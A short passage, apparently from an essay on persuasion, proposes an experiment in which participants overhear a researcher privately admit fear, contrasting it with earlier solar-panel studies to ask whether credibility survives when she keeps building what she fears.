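Another version could follow the solar panel experiments and let participants overhear the researcher privately telling a friend that she is frightened. If participants responded as they did to the solar organiser, those who overheard her would follow her advice whether or not she had resigned. But the solar panels harmed nobody, and participants who learned that the researcher was still building what she feared might believe her and still want nothing more to do with her.
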